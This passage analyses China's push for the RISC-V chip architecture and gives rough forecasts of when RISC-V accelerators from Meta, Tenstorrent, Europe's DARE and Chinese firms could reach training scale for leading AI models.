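The Chinese government has promoted RISC-V to reduce China's dependence on x86 and Arm. An industry alliance had grown to 173 companies by mid-2023, and nine leading chip designers agreed that year to share RISC-V patents. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has released a RISC-V processor called XiangShan, and Alibaba's chip subsidiary has a programme to encourage 150,000 developers to learn RISC-V. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the government was preparing guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V nationwide. CSIS, which describes most of these efforts, counts 12 Chinese organisations and 9 American ones among RISC-V International's 24 premier members.

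Most Chinese RISC-V work concerns general-purpose processors and simple controllers. It could protect China's servers and phones against a cutoff from Arm or Intel, but it does much less for AI training. A Chinese RISC-V accelerator would need the same SMIC capacity and scarce HBM as Huawei's Ascend chips, and its designer would have to build software comparable to what Huawei has been developing since 2018.

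### When RISC-V could reach training scale

There seems to be no published forecast for training a leading model on RISC-V accelerators. In 2025, CSIS expected RISC-V to take at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer electronics, mainly because it lacked software and support. CSIS also cites a projection that the number of RISC-V chips will grow from 2 billion to 20 billion by 2031, but most of those will be small controllers.

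The table gives rough estimates based on the history of other accelerators. It adds Google's one to five years, Amazon's three, or AMD's nine so far to the date of each project's first training chip.

| Project | Starting point | Estimate | Factories and memory | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's MTIA | Training chip in production, 2026 | 2027 to 2031 | TSMC and HBM suppliers keep delivering | Meta's own developers commit to it, as Google's did |
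| Tenstorrent | Galaxy Blackhole, 2026 | 2029, or after 2035 | An outside foundry makes hundreds of thousands of chips | 2029 needs a partner like Anthropic; the later date follows AMD |
| Europe's DARE | Planned chips, 2028 | 2031, or after 2037 | A foreign foundry makes the chips | 2031 needs a developer like Mistral to commit early |

These dates apply if the projects succeed the way earlier companies did, but any of them could fail as Esperanto did. Meta might also limit MTIA to recommendations and running models, as most of its plans suggest.

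China has no comparable starting point, because its leading training chips don't use RISC-V. A Chinese company that began now could reach training scale in three years only with a supply of dies and HBM that even Huawei cannot get. Chinese RISC-V accelerators are therefore unlikely to reach that scale before Ascend does.
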